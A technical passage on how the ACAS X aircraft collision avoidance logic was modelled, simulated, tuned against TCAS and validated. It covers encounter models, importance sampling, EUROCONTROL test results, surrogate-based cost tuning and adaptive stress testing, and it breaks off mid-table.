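Distant traffic can also distort the combined costs, so the system includes only intruders that would cause an RA by themselves. After the system has alerted against one aircraft, the table no longer includes the cost of a first alert, so the system might alert too readily against another. An online reward for not alerting against the second aircraft exactly offsets the missing cost, as both are 0.0025 in that version.

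If one intruder is above and another below, the system can order a level-off and tell the upper aircraft not to descend and the lower one not to climb. This works if both intruders carry collision avoidance systems. If they don't, levelling off at the altitude of one of them leads straight to an NMAC, so the designers forbade level-offs within 150 ft of an intruder without a system. In encounters with two such intruders, the rule cut the risk ratio from 0.072 to 0.041.

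Larger simulations with three aircraft gave these results:

| Aircraft with a system | Risk ratio, ACAS X | Risk ratio, TCAS | Alerts, ACAS X | Alerts, TCAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.104 | 0.130 | 46% | 64% |
| Two | 0.106 | 0.117 | 62% | 79% |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.084 | 65% | 80% |

With three aircraft, ACAS X reduced the risk by 9% to 20% compared with TCAS, much less than the 63% reduction with two aircraft. When two of the three aircraft had a system, ACAS X also caused 31 NMACs per 100,000 encounters that would not have happened if no aircraft had a system, compared with 22 for TCAS. Often an RA against the other equipped aircraft had moved the ownship towards the unequipped one.

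### Traffic advisories and the cockpit display

The TA is not one of the actions in the optimization. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that the system uses the costs for each intruder to decide whether to issue one, but they give no formula. As an encounter becomes more dangerous, the cost of "no advisory" rises toward and then exceeds that of the lowest-cost RA. In the 60/40 example, the two costs differ by only 0.012, so an RA may be close and the crew should already have had a TA.

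Timing the TA is difficult because the TA and the RA have different purposes. According to the FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012), the TA should help pilots find the traffic visually and prepare for an RA, so it has to come early. But the optimized logic delays an RA for as long as waiting has the lower expected cost. Engineers changed the TA logic after flight trials.

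The crew does not see the costs. The FAA planned to keep the TCAS procedures, so an ACAS Xa crew still hears "traffic, traffic" or "climb, climb". The vertical speed indicator still marks the rates to avoid in red and the rates to fly in green.

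## Estimating collision risk and unnecessary alerts in simulation

Mid-air collisions are too rare to measure the effect of ACAS X by counting them. Katz and colleagues put the present rate for jet airliners at about one collision every 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly some 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision every eight or nine years. Estimating the rate to within about 10% would require around 100 collisions, or almost nine centuries of flights.

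Engineers simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions, because fewer than one NMAC in ten becomes a collision. NMACs are also simpler to detect, since a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Engineers run each encounter with and without a collision avoidance system to calculate the risk ratio, and count alerts in the same runs.

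### Where the encounters come from

The developers of ACAS X drew test encounters from four sources:

- recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an RA, which engineers replay with ACAS X in its place;
- encounter models, which generate new encounters with the same statistics as recorded ones;
- models of particular procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, including aircraft that stray towards their neighbours;
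- stress cases, in which engineers set vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to make the encounter as difficult as they can.

Replays give the most direct estimate of how many RAs ACAS X would spare pilots. But a collection of TCAS alerts excludes encounters in which TCAS didn't alert, so replaying it can't show which alerts only ACAS X would issue. The pilots may also have responded to TCAS, in which case the track includes a manoeuvre they wouldn't have flown without the alert.

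Replays also contain too few dangerous encounters to measure safety, so engineers have to generate encounters. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), analysts searched 12 million flight hours of European radar tracks, whether or not TCAS had alerted. They found about 1.6 million encounters that might have triggered some kind of safety alert. The aircraft came very close in only 86 of them, which in the airspace around airports meant within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically. Most of those were still far from an NMAC.

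### Building an encounter model

Engineers had used radar data to model encounters since they tested TCAS in the 1980s. Before work on ACAS X began, researchers built new models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other and extracted variables such as altitudes, speeds and vertical rates from each encounter.

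They then needed the probability of every combination of those variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each have 10 billion combinations, far more than the number of recorded encounters, so counting how often each combination occurred would give zero for nearly all of them. The researchers instead used a Bayesian network, which replaces one huge table of probabilities with a small table for each variable, based on only a few other variables. Speed depends on altitude, for example, because aircraft fly faster higher up. An algorithm uses the data to choose which dependencies to include.

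Katz and colleagues describe the usual arrangement of two networks. The first gives the starting state of both aircraft, and the second gives the probabilities of the next second's values given the current ones. To generate an encounter, the computer draws an altitude, then a speed from the table for that altitude, and so on until the starting state is complete. It then uses the second network to move the aircraft forward one second at a time.

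Suppose the tracks contain 10,000 seconds in which an aircraft was descending at 1,500 ft/min at low altitude, and it began to level off in 300 of them. A simulated aircraft in the same state then has a 3% chance of levelling off each second, and an 84% chance of doing so within a minute. The Gaussian model behind the logic table rarely produces such a level-off, so encounters drawn from the encounter model are a harder and more realistic test than those drawn from the table's own model.

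Engineers use two kinds of encounter model. A correlated model covers encounters involving air traffic control. A controller who sees two aircraft converging may stop one 1,000 ft below the other, so the two paths depend on each other and the model has to generate them together. An uncorrelated model covers aircraft flying under visual flight rules without a controller involved, and it generates each path separately before combining them. Researchers have since built uncorrelated models for gliders, balloons, air ambulance helicopters and small drones, in some cases from infrastructure maps or expert judgement because there were too few recorded flights.

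EUROCONTROL adapted the US correlated model to European traffic, removing the effect of any TCAS alert from the recorded tracks before fitting the model. For the safety tests, its analysts used the 22,876 encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile and might have triggered an RA. They argue that at that range the horizontal miss distance differs from zero only by chance, so they kept the statistics of those encounters but set every horizontal miss distance below 500 ft.

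This makes NMACs much more common in the simulation without distorting the risk ratio much. Vertical RAs hardly affect horizontal distance, so the change multiplies the NMAC probability by about the same factor with and without the system, and that factor cancels in the ratio.

### How many encounters are enough

If the true NMAC probability is p and engineers simulate n encounters, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is

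$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product np is the expected number of NMACs. The relative error is therefore 10% when the simulation produces about 100 NMACs, however many encounters that takes:

| NMAC probability | Encounters needed for a 10% standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.002 | about 50,000 |
| 0.0002 | about 500,000 |
| 0.000000001 | about 100 billion |

Halving the relative error takes four times as many encounters. Measuring a risk that is ten times lower with the same relative error takes ten times as many. In EUROCONTROL's simulations of encounters between two equipped aircraft, about 4 NMACs occurred with either TCAS or ACAS Xa, compared with about 2,280 without any system. A count of 4 has a standard error of about 50%, which is too large to rank the two systems.

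Comparing two systems takes fewer encounters if both are simulated on the same ones. Suppose 190 NMACs occur with TCAS and 160 with ACAS Xa. If the counts came from separate samples, the difference of 30 would have a standard error of about 19, so chance could easily explain it. But suppose the encounters were the same and 130 of them ended in an NMAC with both systems. Then 60 NMACs occurred only with TCAS and 30 only with ACAS Xa. If the systems were equally safe, each of those 90 would be equally likely to have occurred with either system, and a split of 60 to 30 would be more than three standard errors from an even one. EUROCONTROL used such matched comparisons wherever it could.

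### Drawing dangerous encounters on purpose

Most simulated encounters end safely and add little information about NMACs. With importance sampling, engineers draw dangerous encounters more often than the model would and correct for it afterwards. If the encounter model gives encounter x the probability p(x), and the engineers draw it with probability q(x), they multiply its result by the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate from n encounters is

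$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 if it doesn't. An encounter that engineers draw fifty times too often counts for one-fiftieth.

Here is an invented case. One encounter in 100 is tight, and 19% of the tight ones end in an NMAC. Of the ordinary encounters, only 0.01% do. The true NMAC probability is then almost exactly 0.002. The engineers simulate 20,000 encounters, half of each kind:

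| Kind | Share in traffic | Share in sample | Weight | Expected NMACs | Weighted NMACs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 1,900 | 38 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 2 |

The weighted total is 40, which divided by 20,000 gives 0.002, the right answer. The standard error is about 5% of that. If the engineers drew encounters at their natural frequency, they would need about 170,000 of them to get the same standard error.

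Because of the weights, a single NMAC in an ordinary encounter counts as much as 99 in tight ones. If the engineers had misjudged where the danger lies and sampled hardly any encounters from a risky group, they might have seen no NMACs there and reported a risk that was too low, with a small standard error. Katz and colleagues mention one remedy, the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds instead of relying on the engineers' first guess.

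EUROCONTROL similarly oversampled one altitude band. It simulated 6.6 million encounters between equipped aircraft at 5,000 to 13,500 ft and 600,000 in each of the other three bands. This produced about 50 times as many NMACs in the oversampled band as sampling in proportion to traffic would have, so the analysts scaled them down in the totals.

### Optimal only for its own model

If the model used to compute the logic table is wrong, the table may be optimized for the wrong problem, and tests on encounters from the same model won't expose the error. Early in the programme, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki (2010) warned in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* that inaccuracies in the model could leave a deployed system vulnerable, and they evaluated how well the optimized logic tolerates such errors.

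The later experiments described above suggest that the logic performs well with wrong assumptions about random accelerations, but much less well with wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

*On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016), a critique from the University of York, accepts the proof of optimality but argues that someone must still show that an MDP can represent the situation and that its probabilities and costs are right. When a test goes badly, engineers may also struggle to see what to change in the model, because the link between the model and the finished table is indirect. The paper adds that the developers' encounter models came almost entirely from aircraft with pilots on board, and that it was unclear how well they represented encounters between drones.

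Their partial solution was to search for bad encounters instead of estimating how often they happen. No source code for ACAS Xu was public, so they wrote their own version from the 2010 and 2011 reports. They described each encounter between two drones with nine numbers, such as speeds, vertical rates and the time to closest approach. A genetic algorithm started from 200 encounters, simulated each one 100 times with random disturbances, and scored it by how close the aircraft came. It then combined and altered the highest-scoring encounters to make the next 200. Five generations took about five minutes on a laptop. (Adaptive stress testing is a related search that looks for the most likely failures.)

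In most of the worst encounters, one drone climbed towards a second from behind while the second descended. These encounters ended in a collision in 80 to 90 of 100 runs, compared with fewer than 5 in a head-on encounter. Zou and colleagues suggest that the closing speed was so low that the logic didn't alert even when the drones were very close, and a small disturbance then made them collide.

The result is only limited evidence about the real system, because the version tested may not have performed like the original and a search for failures does not estimate how often they would occur. But the model handles this geometry poorly because of how it is built, which is why the 2011 researchers had added extra steps at tau = 0 for aircraft that stay close together.

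Encounter models can have gaps and become outdated. According to EUROCONTROL, the previous European model did not adequately account for encounters like the one at Überlingen, so researchers built a separate stress model for them. The older European models also used data more than a decade old. Since that data was collected, flights above 39,000 ft had become common, and the number of navigation points in one control centre's system had grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000.

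### Tests on European traffic

The design team ran most of the early simulations of ACAS X, including a 2012 comparison with TCAS. European organisations later ran their own. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, tested successive versions in 17 fast simulations and one real-time trial with pilots.

SESAR's *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework* (2019) reports that European airspace would be 16% safer if every aircraft carried ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. RAs would fall by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 ft from another. In the pilot trial, crews found all the RAs satisfactory except one, which they considered too late.

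SESAR was also concerned that ACAS Xa issued no corrective RA (one that requires a change of vertical rate) in twice as many very close encounters as TCAS. ACAS Xa produced more altitude-crossing RAs and more complicated sequences of RAs, including three reversals in a row. SESAR concluded that the benefits of ACAS Xa depend more on crews following RAs faithfully than those of TCAS do.

EUROCONTROL then tested a revised version, known as Change Proposal 1, for the European aviation regulator. Its analysts didn't set out to prove that ACAS Xa was better. They looked for measures on which it was significantly worse than TCAS 7.1. They ran about 140 million simulations, which took three months on cloud computers. These are the main results, with the alert counts taken from the recorded tracks:

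| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk ratio, whole airspace, pilots follow RAs | 0.049 | 0.037 to 0.042 |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores RAs | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.0036 | 0.0040 to 0.0046 |
| RAs in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters without a corrective RA, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
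| Deviations of more than 300 ft, intruder unequipped | 71 | 99 |
| RAs less than 5 seconds after a TA, or with no TA, intruder unequipped | 71 | 104 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower risk applies when intruders broadcast their position by ADS-B. Across the whole airspace, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% compared with TCAS. Most of the reduction came from preventing NMACs that TCAS does not prevent. The systems differed less in the number of NMACs they caused.

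ACAS Xa reduced alerts by more than it reduced risk, and the reduction in alerts is more certain. On recorded encounters, TCAS issued one RA per 7,400 flight hours and ACAS Xa one per 18,800, a 60% reduction. On encounters generated by the model, the reduction was 44%. When both aircraft were equipped and one was levelling off 1,000 ft from the other, ACAS Xa issued 89% fewer RAs on the recorded encounters and 74% fewer on the modelled ones.

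Some of SESAR's concerns did not reappear in EUROCONTROL's modelled encounters, where ACAS Xa issued 43% fewer crossing RAs than TCAS and 71% fewer very complicated sequences. The revision or the newer encounter model may explain this. But reversals against unequipped intruders rose by about 37%.

Alerts were again missing in some very close encounters. SESAR's criteria required a corrective RA in at least 95% of these encounters, and ACAS Xa issued one in 85%. All the missed cases involved aircraft converging very slowly, as in the drone encounters that Zou and colleagues found. But there was no sign in the safety simulations that the missing alerts added much collision risk, and the working groups that write the standard accepted them as a tradeoff for fewer alerts overall. EUROCONTROL recommended that training material warn pilots about them.

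ACAS Xa also did worse between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft carried a system. The extra NMACs came from encounters in which one aircraft was chasing the other vertically and ACAS Xa issued a level-off RA that took the aircraft through the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL argues that ACAS Xa's better performance when one pilot ignores an RA compensates for this. The risk ratio rises by up to 0.001 in this altitude band when both pilots comply, and falls by 0.018 across the whole airspace when one doesn't. The argument assumes that the gain is about as large in this band. If so, it outweighs the loss when more than about one pilot in 18 fails to follow an RA, and European recordings show that far more than that fail to.

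The European tests are only partly independent of the design team. EUROCONTROL used its own radar data, simulator and implementations of the ACAS Xa logic, but its encounter model has the same structure as Lincoln Laboratory's, and the laboratory checked a sample of the encounters.

Risk ratios also vary far more between studies than between the two systems. For encounters in which both aircraft are equipped and one pilot ignores RAs, Kuchar and Drumm earlier obtained 0.23 for TCAS in Europe, six times EUROCONTROL's figure. The studies used different encounter models and different versions of TCAS, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

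### Pilots in the simulations

EUROCONTROL's simulated pilots either responded exactly as the TCAS logic assumes or ignored their RAs. Stroeve, a researcher at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, objects to this practice in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. He argues that validation has relied on simulating very large sets of encounters and paid too little attention to sensor errors and variation between pilots.

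Using fixed rather than random settings can affect how ACAS Xa compares with TCAS. Van Beek simulated the same encounters with fixed settings and with random errors and responses, and the average separation was smaller in the random runs for both systems. Other simulations of synthetic encounters have found that conventional methods often underestimate the NMAC probability, and that they do so more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. ACAS Xa's 16% to 24% advantage with punctual pilots may therefore be too high for real crews. But its largest advantage, about 47%, came when one pilot didn't respond at all. Most real crews fall between these two cases, and EUROCONTROL did not simulate pilots who respond late or weakly.

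## Tuning the costs against safety and operational measures

Before engineers can use simulations to compare two sets of costs, they have to decide what makes one better. A system judged only by its risk ratio could alert constantly and still score well. The ACAS X developers therefore also scored each version on operational measures, many of which came from experience with TCAS.

### Measures beyond the risk ratio

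| Measure | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Total alerts | An RA interrupts the crew, and once the aircraft manoeuvres, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other traffic |
| Alerts at normal separation (500 ft or 1,000 ft) | Both aircraft are where they should be, so the alert teaches crews to distrust the system |
| Size of the demanded change in vertical rate | A large change takes the aircraft further from its cleared path and possibly towards a third aircraft |
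| Reversals | Pilots find them surprising and may hesitate to start the opposite manoeuvre |
| Altitude crossings | Pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, and the manoeuvre may contradict their clearance |

Holland and colleagues call an RA disruptive if it requires a climb or a descent. A level-off disturbs the flight less, because the crew often intends to level off anyway. Preventive RAs such as "Do not climb" require no change.

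The 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues describes an encounter in which TCAS did badly on several of these measures. Two aircraft were about to level off 500 ft apart. TCAS ordered a descent through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed to a climb two seconds later, and ordered a level-off seven seconds after that. In the same encounter, ACAS X issued one RA, "do not descend", and the crew probably did not intend to descend anyway.

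### Fifteen months of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the team tuned the logic for a flight test in August 2013. Each iteration had four steps:

1. Engineers simulated the new logic and TCAS in the same encounters. They used millions of generated encounters to measure safety and more than 100,000 recorded TCAS alerts, from 21 busy US terminal areas, to measure operations.
2. They compared the results and listed the areas where ACAS X was acceptable or deficient. The rule was that it had to equal or beat TCAS on every measure.
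3. Experts described the behaviour they wanted instead and ranked their requests.
4. The tuning team worked out which costs affected that behaviour, changed them or added new ones, and recomputed the table.

The team completed nine tuning iterations in 15 months. The computer needed only minutes to produce a table, so most of that time must have gone into simulation, analysis and discussion. The team also examined hundreds of encounters individually. When they found behaviour they disliked, they described it in general terms so that a computer could search for it in all the other encounters.

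The first version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS but would have been hard to fly with, because it issued nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. By the ninth iteration, ACAS X reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. SESAR later found sequences of three reversals in the version it tested, so the ban had either been dropped or did not cover every kind of reversal.

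During tuning, ACAS X went from issuing 54% more crossing RAs than TCAS to issuing 53% fewer. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing RA, the ninth version of ACAS X issued no alert, and in many of those the aircraft would have passed each other at a safe horizontal distance.

Improving one measure can worsen another, as happened with disruptive alerts. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall but ordered more climbs and descents. The team raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one. For an aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min, a level-off changes the rate by 1,500 ft/min and a standard descent changes it by 3,000, so the added cost was lower for the level-off. By the ninth iteration, ACAS X issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

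But strengthenings rose to 6% above the TCAS rate, because a gentle first advisory is sometimes not enough. TCAS tends to order a strong manoeuvre first and then ease it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, and ACAS X did so 14 times.

The increase broke the rule that ACAS X had to match TCAS on every measure, but the team accepted it. This seems a good trade in most encounters, because the crew flies a smaller manoeuvre and never hears a second instruction. When the system strengthens its first instruction, though, the pilot has less time to respond. This may be one reason ACAS Xa was more sensitive than TCAS to slow pilots in later tests.

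### Early results against TCAS

The 2012 article reports on the logic after six tuning runs. Its bar chart gives these numbers of alerts in recorded encounters:

| Encounter type | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 ft separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 ft separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |
| Other | 36,792 | 29,144 | −21% |
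| All | 88,474 | 58,549 | −34% |
| All except parallel approaches | 80,894 | 48,186 | −40% |

The article says that ACAS X reduced the overall alert rate by 40%. That is only true without the parallel approaches, the one category in which ACAS X did worse. With them, the cut is 34%. (The larger "other" total must belong to TCAS, because the reverse would make the cut only 18%, or 24% without parallel approaches.)

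The safety figures are also inconsistent. The risk ratio was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a reduction of 46%. The article gives the reduction as 47% and three sentences later says that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

A year later, Holland and colleagues reported a risk ratio of 0.0148 for ACAS X, 59% lower than the 0.0360 for TCAS. The TCAS figure had fallen by more than half since 2012, which suggests that the simulations had changed and that part of the apparent progress may come from that change. They give the reduction in alerts as 50% in the text but 59% in the summary table.

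All these alert counts come from recordings that the team had also used for tuning, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. Like any replay of TCAS alerts, the counts also leave out alerts that only ACAS X would issue.

Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, gives later counts for a larger set, which includes parallel approaches, military aircraft and formation flights:

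| Logic | Encounters with an alert | Share of TCAS figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS 7.1 | 140,265 | 100% |
| Run 9, flight-tested in 2013 | 98,546 | 70% |
| Run 11, tuned for altimeter bias | 118,576 | 85% |
| Run 12, radio measurements only | 94,035 | 67% |
| Run 12, with ADS-B | 86,115 | 61% |

On this set, the flight-tested logic cut alerts by only 30%, which is a better guide to the reduction in an airspace containing all those flights. Tuning for altimeter bias then removed about half of that reduction, because aircraft may be closer than their measured altitudes indicate and it is worth alerting at larger measured separations. Run 12 recovered the lost reduction and was also safer than Run 11 when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

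In independent tests by EUROCONTROL, a later version issued 60% fewer RAs on recorded European encounters, close to the design team's best figures. It reduced risk by 16% to 24%, much less than the design team's 59%. The airspace, encounter model and logic all differed, so the comparison can't show which of them accounts for the gap.

### Why parallel approaches need a separate mode

Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that parallel approaches accounted for 92.6% of recorded RAs in the San Francisco area, 56.3% in Atlanta and 54.1% in Denver. Pilots there often switch TCAS to a mode that gives only TAs, which also turns off RAs against every other aircraft.

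A normal approach to one of two parallel runways can look like the start of a collision. Aircraft join the final approach path at an angle. At 30° and 140 knots, an aircraft moves sideways at about 118 ft per second, so a straight-line projection takes it across a runway 3,000 ft away in 25 seconds. The pilot nearly always straightens out in time. Aircraft also weave slightly as they settle on the path, or slowly overtake an aircraft approaching the other runway.

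The designers of ACAS X left parallel approaches out of the model they used for optimization, because these approaches carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The computed logic therefore did not account for the other aircraft turning onto the approach path to its own runway, and it alerted even more often than TCAS.

ACAS Xo applies separate costs and settings to one aircraft that the crew selects, which is the one on the parallel approach. The ordinary ACAS Xa logic still covers all other traffic, because raising the alert cost for every aircraft would weaken protection elsewhere.

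The special logic still has to catch real mistakes. Smith calculated how quickly it must alert when the runways are 3,000 ft apart and the ownship's pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. In the worst geometry, the alert must come within about 9 seconds of the turn if the neighbour suddenly veers 30° towards the ownship, and within about 4 seconds if it veers 45°.

### Letting a computer search for the costs

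Smith counted 46 design parameters in ACAS X. Trying ten values for each of just five parameters would give 100,000 combinations, and each one requires a new table and a new round of simulations. The FAA's team needed roughly 20 minutes per trial in 2014. At that rate, testing all 100,000 combinations would take almost four years.

Surrogate modelling reduces the number of trials. The computer tests a few settings in full and fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, to the results. It then uses the surrogate to decide what to test next. Smith's version worked as follows:

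1. From the 46 parameters, Smith picked eight that seemed relevant to parallel approaches, varied them, and kept the five with the largest effects. These were the alert cost, the height and width of the zone that the logic treats as a conflict, the number of seconds for which it may keep alerting once the aircraft are horizontally in conflict, and the distance at which it switches to a calculation for slowly converging aircraft.
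2. He tested 40 combinations, spread evenly over the possible values, in 100,000 simulated encounters each.
3. He gave each combination a score, 0.95 times the risk ratio plus 0.05 times the share of safe encounters with an alert. Lower is better.
4. He fitted a Kriging model to the scores. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, and gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested setting. The uncertainty grows with distance from the tested ones.
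5. The computer tested the most promising setting, refitted the model and repeated this 80 times.

"Most promising" means the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. If that best score is y_min, and the model predicts a score ŷ with standard deviation s, the expected improvement is

$$E = (y_{\min}-\hat y)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\min}-\hat y}{s}$$

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Take an invented case in which the best score so far is 0.0080. Setting A has a predicted score of 0.0079 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and setting B has 0.0090 with 0.0020. The expected improvement is 0.00014 for A and 0.00040 for B. The computer tests B, although B will probably turn out worse than the current best, because it has a chance of being much better.

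The best score came from the 103rd of the 120 combinations. Compared with ACAS Xa, it had a 50% higher alert cost and a conflict zone 72% narrower. Smith tested it on the tuning encounters and on two other sets. One of these contained frequent blunders and the other only ordinary deviations from the approach path:

| Encounters | Risk ratio, ACAS Xo | Risk ratio, TCAS | Unnecessary alerts, ACAS Xo | Unnecessary alerts, TCAS |
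| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used for tuning | 0.0014 | 0.0049 | 12.9% | 35.8% |
| New, with blunders | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| New, ordinary deviations | 0.0192 | 0.1090 | 4.2% | 18.1% |

The risk ratios in the first two rows are based on only a few NMACs (two against seven in the tuning set), so they are weak evidence of which system is safer. The differences in alerts are far too large to be due to chance, and they also appear in encounters that Smith had not used for tuning.

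ACAS Xo also failed in some cases. When the neighbour turned towards the ownship at a steady 3° per second in the worst geometry, it alerted 10 seconds after the turn began, one second too late, and the aircraft passed 63 ft apart vertically. A gradual turn looks harmless at first and is harder to detect than a sudden change of course.

Smith also tuned only for runways 3,000 ft apart. At equal altitude, the tuned logic alerts against any aircraft within 2,125 ft, compared with 1,375 ft for TCAS. Some US airports have parallel runways only 700 ft apart. There, these settings would presumably alert against an aircraft alongside at the same altitude, so those runways would need different settings.

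The search found more than one good combination of settings. The 68th combination had an alert cost of 0.0050 and the 103rd had one of 0.0038, and several other settings also differed. Yet the two had the same risk ratio and nearly the same unnecessary alert rate, 13.0% for the 68th and 12.9% for the 103rd. This is another reason not to read the alert cost as a measure of how bad the designers considered an alert.

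### Who sets the weights

Automated search moves the judgement from the costs to the weights in the score. In Smith's tuning set, 1,429 encounters would have ended in an NMAC without a system and 98,571 would not. One extra NMAC raises the risk ratio by 0.0007, which at weights of 95% and 5% has the same effect on the score as about 1,300 extra unnecessary alerts. Smith repeated the search with other weights:

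| Weight on risk ratio | Unnecessary alerts that equal one NMAC | NMACs at chosen setting | Unnecessary alert rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97.5% | 2,700 | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% | 1,300 | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% | 850 | 3 | 13.1% |
| 90% | 620 | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% | 390 | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% | 280 | 8 | 10.3% |

Smith chose 95% after looking at these results and ranking settings by hand. The searches did not always find the best setting. At weights of 97.5%, 92.5% and 90%, the setting from the 95% search scores better than the one found by the search at that weight, although a difference of one NMAC could be due to chance.

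Choosing the better of two systems is easier than deciding whether an NMAC is worth 600 alerts or 2,700, and a computer can work out the weights from such choices. For example, Smith considered one NMAC and a 17.0% alert rate worse than two NMACs and a 12.9% alert rate. With a score of the same form, the weight on the risk ratio must then be below 98.3%. He also considered four NMACs and 11.6% worse than two and 12.9%, so the weight must be above 90.3%. Another well-chosen pair would narrow this range further.

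John Lepird, then a student at MIT, developed this idea for ACAS X. His *Multi-objective optimization of next-generation aircraft collision avoidance software* (2015) criticizes earlier work for tuning the design parameters against a single measure of performance. It introduces an algorithm that infers a utility function, a formula that scores each combination of results, from the designers' preferences. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) extends the approach to engineering design in general. A Bayesian method gives each possible set of weights a probability and updates it after every answer from a designer, so one careless answer doesn't rule out the right weights.

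Lepird also used a genetic algorithm that optimizes several measures at once without combining them into a single score. Such an algorithm typically produces a range of settings, none of which can improve on one measure without getting worse on another, and people choose among them. He reports that the two methods together tuned the parameters more effectively than existing work.

The FAA's team had a similar arrangement by 2014. According to Castle, the computer recomputed the table in about 5 minutes and simulated it in about 20, and the surrogate model picked the next settings in 5 seconds. Once a week, analysts reviewed the best candidates and stated their preferences, and the team updated the score. Running continuously, the search could test about 500 settings between meetings, whereas the manual process had produced nine versions in 15 months.

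Even with weekly meetings, the search can waste many trials on settings that the analysts would have rejected at once. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general method that alternates between searching and asking decision-makers which of two outcomes they prefer.

Tuning still relies on much expert judgement. People choose the measures, the form of the score and which parameters the computer may change. Smith used prior knowledge to exclude 38 of the 46 parameters from the study. People also choose the encounters. Smith's tuning set made large deviations up to 1,000 times more common than in the recorded tracks, and a different factor would have changed the balance between NMACs and alerts, as changing a weight does.

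An automated search can also keep a logic that scores well but behaves badly in ways nobody has thought to measure. The team found the encounter with ten reversals by looking at encounters, and only then changed the costs to prevent it.

The preferences also depend on whom the engineers ask. Holland and colleagues prioritized alerts at 500 ft separation because these are the largest group of alerts in the United States, but they note that other countries rarely use that kind of separation. European monitoring had found frequent alerts when aircraft level off 1,000 ft apart. A panel of European controllers comparing the same pairs of systems might well have preferred a different table.

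## Searching the finished table for failures, and proving what can be proved

A risk ratio is an average over many encounters, so a system with a low risk ratio can still fail badly in a few situations. Engineers can look for such situations in TCAS by reading its rules, but the ACAS X table is too large to read. The version that researchers examined in 2015 covers about 650 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories, and a reviewer who checked one per second would need more than 20,000 years. Running every path through the program at least once, as software testers often do, wouldn't help much either, because the decisions depend mostly on the numbers in the table and very little on the code that reads them.

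Researchers have used learning algorithms to search simulations for failures, calculated the probability of particular failures in a simplified model, and proved theorems about which advisories are safe.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to reach an NMAC. This is more useful to engineers than finding just any encounter that ends in one, which is easy. For example, no system can prevent an NMAC when an intruder dives at the ownship in the last few seconds, but pilots almost never do this.

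The method, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it, is a second decision problem in which the algorithm plays against the collision avoidance system. Each second, the algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as the intruder's accelerations, the pilot's delay and the sensor errors. It tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to an NMAC at time } T$$

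where x_t is the disturbance at second t and p is its probability in state s_t. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward, needs this goal as a reward for each run:

- every second, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- at the end, a fixed reward (zero or more) if the run ended in an NMAC;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

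The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so a likelier path has a higher total. Here are four invented runs, with a fixed reward of zero:

| Run | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
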